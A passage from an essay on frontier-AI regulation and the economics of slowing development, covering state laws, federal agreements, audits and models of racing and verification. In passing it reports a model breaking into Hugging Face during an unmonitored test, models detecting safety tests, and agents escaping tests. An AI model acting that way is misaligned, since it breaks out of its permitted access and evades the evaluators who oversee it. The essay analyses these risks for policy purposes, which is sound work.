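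A first violation can cost up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million. The state is also creating an office for this purpose within its Department of Financial Services, and the largest developers will pay for it. These developers may not operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* lists the penalty for failing to file as $1,000 a day, a trivial sum for such companies.

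The department's authority to write rules may be its more important power. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes that authority as broad, so the department may be able to make the requirements more specific as it learns what companies submit, without waiting for a new law.

New York's legislators dropped two of the safeguards that experts rated most highly, outside audits and whistleblower protection. Both were in earlier drafts of the RAISE Act but not in the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California's earlier SB 1047 would have required outside audits, starting in 2028 according to an earlier analysis by the California State Assembly. So the measure that Uuk's respondents chose most often has failed to become law in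 both states. Audits cost more than disclosure and can produce unwelcome findings, which probably explains much of the resistance. But it was also reasonable to object that nobody had yet agreed what an auditor of AI models should check.

### Voluntary commitments in Washington

The US federal government has taken a less formal route. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October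 2026 article in Lawfare, argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

None of the state laws could have taken a model out of use so quickly. The episode shows that a government can restrain a leading company, but it is a poor example of how to do it. The Information (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials were still withholding the details in early November. If the tests and the standard for passing them are secret, companies can't prepare for them and independent experts can't judge whether the tests measure the right things. Officials could also favour one company over another without anyone being able to show it.

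This case fits Kapoor and Narayanan's idea of an extraordinary intervention well, because it restricted a company's products without the normal lawmaking process. Supporters of a slowdown have as much reason to object to that as its opponents do, since an official who can impose a restriction at their own discretion can lift it just as easily.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed on 29 September, is more open but has no clear penalty. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

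The order of these dates is awkward because companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled the standards. The companies will also be the auditors' clients. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they follow detailed accounting rules and are legally liable if they approve false accounts. Without comparable rules, an AI auditor could easily confirm that a company has a safety policy while saying little about whether its models are safe. Even so, having six auditors at work in January would be a considerable improvement on what either state requires.

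### The Paris Call

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web (2026) reported a safety group's criticism in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The agreement has no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

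The Paris Call binds nobody, as its critics say, and it asks for outside testing only "where appropriate", so a company can decide against it. The promise to share alerts is more useful, because a fault in one company's agents may well exist in another's, and a warning can help even if only some developers receive it. Sharing a warning also requires little of a company, so companies have less reason to break that promise than a promise to delay a release.

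### Who checks, and what happens on failure

The table compares the main safeguards as of 5 December 2026. It includes explanation rights and human oversight, which were not on Uuk's list, because European law relies heavily on them.

| Safeguard | What is binding now | Who checks | What happens on failure | If the system stays opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | No general duty; signers of the EU code promise outside evaluation, and six companies have promised Washington to hire auditors by 31 December | The AI Office for the code; no named enforcer for the accord | EU fines if a company can't show compliance another way; no stated penalty under the accord | Works for a company's conduct, only partly for its models |
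| Testing before release | The EU requires it for the largest models; California requires companies to publish what they did; federal access is voluntary on paper | The AI Office; California's attorney general; federal officials | EU fines of up to 3% of turnover; up to $1 million in California; possible federal restrictions | Finds common faults, but can miss rare or hidden ones |
| Incident reporting | Required in the EU and California; in New York from 1 January 2027 | The AI Office; state offices | Fines | Works once somebody notices the harm |
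| Explanation of decisions | EU data-protection law covers some automated decisions, and US law covers refusals of credit; the AI Act adds a right for high-risk uses | Data-protection and credit regulators; courts | Fines, damages or a new decision | Often weak, because the true reasons may be unavailable |
| Human oversight | EU data-protection law gives a right to human review of some automated decisions; the AI Act's wider duty starts on 2 December 2027 | Data-protection authorities; later, national AI regulators | Fines | Works only if the person has other evidence to go on |
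| Whistleblower protection | California protects safety staff; EU protection covers breaches of the AI Act; the RAISE Act has none | Courts and public authorities | Court orders; the employer may have to pay legal costs | Works for misconduct, not for undiscovered faults |

Most of these safeguards address what Burrell called secrecy, and none requires a developer to explain how a frontier model works internally.

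An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether managers overruled the safety team, and whether monitoring was switched on, all without understanding how the model works internally. For example, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, and an auditor could have discovered this. Judging whether the model itself is safe is much harder, because the auditor has to rely on the same kinds of test as the developer, and the model may detect them.

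Opacity threatens explanation rights more directly than any other safeguard, but the EU's Court of Justice has found a partial solution. In February 2025 it ruled in the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the check had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

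A company can do this with a model it doesn't understand by changing the inputs and running the model again. The applicant might learn that she would have passed with €200 more in monthly income, which is true and useful. But she doesn't learn whether the model treated her income sensibly. With hundreds of inputs, there may also be thousands of small changes that would have reversed the decision, and the company chooses which ones to mention. Rudin's readable models avoid this problem, so a strict right to reasons gives lenders a good motive to use them.

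Human oversight is easier to require than to make effective. The AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, avoid trusting them too much, and stop them. But the doctors who could overrule the hospital algorithm corrected little of its bias. They saw a score without the information that would have shown it was wrong. A person who checks an opaque system needs independent evidence, such as the patient's medical history, and enough time to look at it. A law that requires a person to approve every decision mainly shifts the blame to that person if they have only thirty seconds for each one.

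Whistleblowers can reveal problems that auditors don't know to ask about. Under California's SB 53, a company that punishes a protected employee must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. But the law protects only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who noticed a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report that their employer has broken the law, though many worrying things that happen inside AI companies are legal.

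The laws also leave out much of what the Delphi experts feared. Of the five risks the experts kept above 10 per cent, environmental harm, inequality and concentrated power would normally build up over years. SB 53 and the RAISE Act count only catastrophes that arise from a single incident, so neither law requires developers to assess these three. Audits and incident reports would do little to reduce them anyway. Saeri and colleagues suggest competition policy and labour protection instead, and governments can pursue both without waiting for anyone to explain how a model works.

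## Would slowing development make AI safer?

The laws now in force make AI companies publish plans and report incidents, but they don't provide more time to study a model before its release. Supporters of a slowdown want that time because some harms are irreversible. Economists have studied whether to wait before taking irreversible actions since the 1970s, at first to decide what to do with undeveloped land.

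### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when a society should permanently develop a natural area. The economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. A government that leaves a valley alone can still flood it for a reservoir later, but it can't undo the flooding. If people will know more next year about what the valley is worth, keeping the choice open has its own value, which economists call quasi-option value. The OECD defines this as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible step. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that it is never negative and exists only if the decision maker learns something by waiting and is free to wait.

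The same reasoning applies to an opaque AI system. Suppose that releasing it brings a benefit B, but that with probability p it is dangerous and does irreversible harm H. Studying it first costs C in delay and has a chance d of revealing the danger if there is one. When the study does reveal the danger, society avoids H but gives up B, so waiting pays if

p × d × (H − B) > C.

Suppose B = 100, H = 2,000, p = 5 per cent and C = 10. Immediate release then does as much harm as good on average, since 5 per cent of 2,000 is 100, so whether waiting is better depends on d, the study's chance of finding the danger. If d is 50 per cent, waiting gains 47.5 and loses 10. If d is 5 per cent, waiting gains only 4.75 and still loses 10. The break-even value of d is about 10.5 per cent. A pause in which nobody knows what to look for has a very low d, which was Amodei's objection to the 2023 letter.

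The formula leaves out false alarms. Tossing a coin would flag half of the dangerous systems, but also half of the safe ones. Giving up those safe systems would lose 95 per cent × 50 per cent × 100 = 47.5, which is exactly the benefit the formula assigns to the coin toss. A study therefore has to distinguish dangerous systems from safe ones.

The formula also assumes that people can learn about the danger without releasing the system, which Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, treat as the crucial assumption. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the sea, so uncertainty is a reason to drill at least one well. But biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down, so there uncertainty is a reason to wait. AI has dangers of both kinds. OpenAI could test Astra's skill at cyberattacks in a laboratory,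 but it discovered how sycophantic its ChatGPT update was only after millions of people had used it. The case for waiting is therefore stronger when the worry is a dangerous ability than when it is a gradual effect on society.

Two more omissions may make delay look better than it is. The formula has only one decision maker, so no rival releases a similar system in the meantime. It also treats the study itself as harmless, although the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. However, the formula includes only full release or none, leaving out limited release, which may provide much of the information at a fraction of the risk.

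### Adopting a technology while its harms are uncertain

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) extends the problem to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and a sector that has switched may be unable to switch back. The damage grows with the technology's power. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming.

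Under these assumptions, a planner who cares about everyone should introduce the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where it could do the least damage and speeding up later. In the numerical example, the technology initially has a 20 per cent chance of being disastrous, and any disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. The chance falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3 per cent after 40. Half of the affected sectors cannot switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year, full adoption of the new one takes about 40 years if it grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

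A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, but only when a disaster would destroy more than the technology produces. Faster improvement also makes the technology more destructive sooner, and when most of its benefits lie far in the future, a delay of a few years gives up relatively little. For smaller damages, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

Companies left to themselves adopt a new technology too early, because other people bear part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, with dangerous sectors before safer ones. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A uniform tax on the technology delays adoption in every sector but can't change the order, whereas a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors can.

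The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts, and much faster adoption would be justified if a disaster would become apparent sooner. The model also covers the use of a technology, not the research that improves it, so it supports the EU's special rules for high-risk uses more strongly than it supports a limit on training frontier models.

Like the simple formula, it assumes that people learn at the same rate however few of them use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that a regulator is more likely to notice that AI is harmful when more people use it. Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two years, does damage of 3 a year if it is harmful, and has a 40 per cent chance of being harmful. Full adoption then loses 0.2 on average in the first year. By the second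 year the regulator knows whether AI is harmful and can withdraw it if it is, so that year is worth 0.6 on average. Adopting quickly is therefore the right choice, despite the expected loss in the first year. If nobody can reverse the adoption, the second year loses another 0.2 on average and full adoption is not worthwhile, although Gans finds that a partial start can still be worthwhile when the odds are only slightly unfavourable.

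These two papers give opposite advice mainly because they disagree about where evidence comes from and whether people can reverse their decisions. Gans's reversible case applies to a chatbot on a company's servers, but not to a model whose weights are public. The argument for caution is much stronger for a model of that kind.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Extinction is the extreme case of irreversible harm. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much of that risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a fixed annual chance of killing everyone. Society should keep using it until

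value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ annual risk.

People in the United States today value a year of life at about 6 times what they consume in a year. In Jones's model, if the risk is 1 per cent a year, it makes sense to continue AI development until people are rich enough for that ratio to reach 10. If the risk is 2 per cent, the threshold is 5, so society should stop immediately. Jones calls these risk figures "completely made up", but they show that the decision can depend on a difference in risk that nobody can measure.

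The answer also depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, a society facing the 1 per cent risk should run AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57 per cent richer and has run a 4 per cent risk of extinction. Economists often use values of γ above 1.

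In a second model, society faces the whole risk at once when it adopts AI, and Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking. Jones assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year.

| How quickly extra income loses value | AI raises growth to 10% a year | AI makes consumption unlimited | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
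| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more, but longer lives justify much more risk. The median estimate in the AI Impacts survey was a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. When γ is 2, that is about the most risk that faster growth alone could justify, but it is far below the limit if AI also halves the death rate. People who agree on the danger can therefore disagree about whether to go ahead because they differ on how much AI will improve medicine.

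Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it, so none of this shows that society should hurry. He notes that it may be best to wait until further work can no longer reduce the risk before applying his calculation. His assumptions do suggest that waiting would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. If AI would cut annual deaths from 1 per cent of the population to 0.5 per cent, a one-year delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by about half a percentage point to save as many living people as would die because of the delay. That is four times the yearly reduction implied by the earlier calculation, which assumed that AI would save 10 million lives a year.

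Spending more on reducing AI's existential risk might make AI safer without slowing development. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on this is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if we give no weight to future generations. This finding depends on whether the spending would actually reduce the risk.

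### When a slower leader helps a faster rival

The most common objection to a slowdown is that only careful developers would obey it. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this danger. In the model, several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of caution, s, between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus caution wins. The winner's caution is also the probability that its AI is safe. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds a rival winning.

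Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's skill, and that the leader is ahead by Δ. To win, the follower has to choose a caution below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it, while losing is worth s(1 − e). The follower prefers to lose only if

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), that is, if s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader's caution can therefore be at most Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), its caution is 0.2 and disaster follows four times out of five. If e falls to 0.4, its caution can rise to 0.5. A leader that loses half its lead to an unproductive pause can be only half as cautious in the final stage of development.

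"Racing to the Precipice" also found that adding teams can make disaster more likely, and so can better information about everyone's skill, because a team that knows how far behind it is can work out how much caution it must give up to win. This makes it harder to combine a slowdown with openness, and it is a reason for inspectors to confirm that companies are keeping to a limit without publishing how capable each company's models are. The model has important limitations, since it assumes that teams can't make agreements, that only one team wins and that there is no second chance. Its results also support cooperation, because sharing the benefits of AI lowers e, the enmity between teams, and so gives every team less to lose by being cautious.

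How long a leader can pause before its rivals catch up depends on how those rivals make progress. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a follower six months behind the leader, which at first gets about 81 per cent of its progress by copying the leader's discoveries. If the leader halts, the follower soon has little left to copy, so it needs about 12 months to catch up instead of six. These figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements and Gan's assumptions, not from measurements. If they are roughly right, a leading country acting alone could take the shorter end of Amodei's "extra year or two" without losing its lead, but not the longer end.

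A badly designed domestic rule can also make the world less safe. In the same scenario, a monthly limit on risk lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the global chance, because it slows the leader most near the end, when the follower can catch up with a model that is very capable but less safe. Rules that reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research spread the delay more evenly. Better protection against theft and copying would also give the leader more time, and it doesn't require the follower's consent.

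### Jumps in progress and the supply of safety research

A slowdown could also fail because progress could leap forward when it ends. Companies would keep buying chips during a pause. In Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling the amount used for research doubles the speed of research. At those rates, a company that stopped research for a year and then resumed it as before would advance twice as fast from the same starting point, and safety researchers would have less time to react to each new ability.

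This is an argument against ending the limits all at once. If the company normally uses half of its computing power for research, it could follow its original path a year late using an eighth, leaving three-eighths for safety research. But a regulator would have to keep limiting the company after the pause officially ended, just when the company was most eager to make up for lost time.

Delay also exposes people to each model for longer. Gan separates the danger of having a model in the world, which adds up month by month, from the danger of training a more capable one. Slower development increases the first danger, because the same progress takes more months, and leaves the second unchanged. The extra time makes people safer only if safety research reduces both dangers by more than the longer exposure adds.

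Nobody knows how productive safety research is. Without protection, the scenario's most capable model is about 57 times as dangerous as a proposed limit of roughly 1 per cent a month allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. At the assumed rate, this would take about 17 months with all computing power devoted to safety. If research were half as productive, it would take more than 34 months, but in the scenario a rival catches up after 30. A government that had promised firm limits on both danger and delay would then have to break one of them.

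Safety researchers also need advanced models to study. That was a good reason not to stop in 2020, but it is much weaker now that models break into real networks. A slowdown would also leave existing models available for study. Gan's analysis of timing supports neither a very early pause nor a very late one. Research on later models may be more productive, and its lessons have less time to go out of date, but waiting for those models leaves people unprotected in the meantime, and a late pause can't repair damage that an earlier model has already done.

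### What inspectors would have to count

A country can slow down alone for only a limited time, so a longer slowdown requires an agreement, and rivals will want to verify one another's compliance. Some of the things an agreement could limit are much easier to observe than others.

| What the agreement limits | What inspectors need to observe | How a developer could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | All large stocks of AI chips | Hide or smuggle chips |
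| Training runs | Whether chips are training models or serving customers | Disguise training as ordinary use |
| Shares of computing power | How a company classifies its work, and what safety research it publishes | Relabel other research as safety work |
| Automated research | Which models write the code and run the experiments | Use a newer model in secret |
| Monthly risk | The danger itself, as outside assessors estimate it | Withhold the most worrying evidence |

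Chips are the most promising thing to count today. Few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a frontier data centre uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. But counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for. Gan cites research suggesting that outsiders could monitor computing power and distinguish training from serving customers. That distinction is becoming less clear, because in reinforcement learning a model produces huge numbers of answers, much as it does for customers. Embedded evaluators can look inside a company that invites them, but no agreement lets the United States and China inspect each other's laboratories.

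Automated research would be the hardest to police. One employee of a frontier company told Field and colleagues that verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". Programmers have used software to improve software for decades, so self-improvement is hard even to define. Some participants thought enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. A former employee called fixed limits "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". That description is fair, since a crude limit on chips would restrict some harmless work but would be harder to dispute than a judgement about risk.

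Rivals also have to detect cheating early enough to respond. In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, computing power keeps growing while AI abilities stay frozen, so a country that secretly resumes research reaches the frontier faster the later it starts. A country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if it resumed at the beginning of the pause, but fewer than six if it resumed after two years. As this warning time shrinks, inspections have to become more thorough, until they cost more than the pause is worth to one of the countries. In the main example, the pause reaches this limit after about 19 months. Joint safety research that each side can verify extends the limit to between 25 and 26 months, and halving the cost of inspection extends it to almost 32. If inspection costs twice as much, the agreement isn't worth making.

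The AI Futures Project's plan includes a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, which is longer than any of these limits. Under the plan, both sides would lose the computing power added since signing. This could help a good deal, because that growth shortens the warning time, but it would work only for chips that inspectors know about. Gan also counts inspection purely as an expense, although governments may fear that inspectors who can see enough to detect cheating might also see enough to steal secrets or find targets.

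### China's response and Washington's

The Chinese government reacted coolly to Amodei's essay of September 2026. Collins (2026), in TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'?*, reports that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, and that officials linked the proposals to a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world, so this reaction is unsurprising.

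The reported remarks were objections to how Amodei presented his proposal. They did not cover whether China would accept an equal limit that both countries could verify, so they are weak evidence that agreement is impossible. They do suggest a problem with his plan for democracies to coordinate first and then approach authoritarian governments, because China could easily see the first step as an alliance against it.

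The American government was at least as discouraging. President Trump ruled out a slowdown, saying the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Each government can point to the other as its reason for continuing. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thought an agreement could be even harder to reach than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Narrower agreements, such as one to warn each other when an AI agent escapes from a test, are easier to imagine because neither country would give up any of its lead.

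### Asilomar and other restraints

Scientists have sometimes paused risky research voluntarily. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and a group of colleagues asked researchers worldwide to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated danger, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued binding guidelines for the research it funded, and it relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated.

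Asilomar shows that researchers can stop before anyone has been hurt, design safeguards, and start again. It is a good precedent for a short pause with a specific task, but a much weaker one for a long pause between commercial rivals. Recombinant DNA research was a small field, public agencies paid for much of it, and hardly anyone was yet making money from the results. Frontier AI companies have investors to satisfy and customers who depend on them.

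Biology also provides a warning about promises that nobody checks. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and had no inspection system. It then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly using the new genetic techniques.

Rivals have kept other agreements better. Gan points to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which nearly every country phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Industry could develop substitutes for those chemicals, and scientists can detect cheating by measuring the air, as they did when emissions of one banned gas rose in eastern China in the 2010s. Air measurements can't detect a company training a forbidden AI model, and nobody has a harmless substitute for superintelligence.

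In the agreements of 1972, American and Soviet negotiators limited missile launchers, which satellites could see, but not the number of warheads on each missile. Both countries then put more warheads on their missiles. Developers under a limit on chips would have a similar incentive to get more out of each chip, so negotiators would have to lower the limit regularly as training methods improved.
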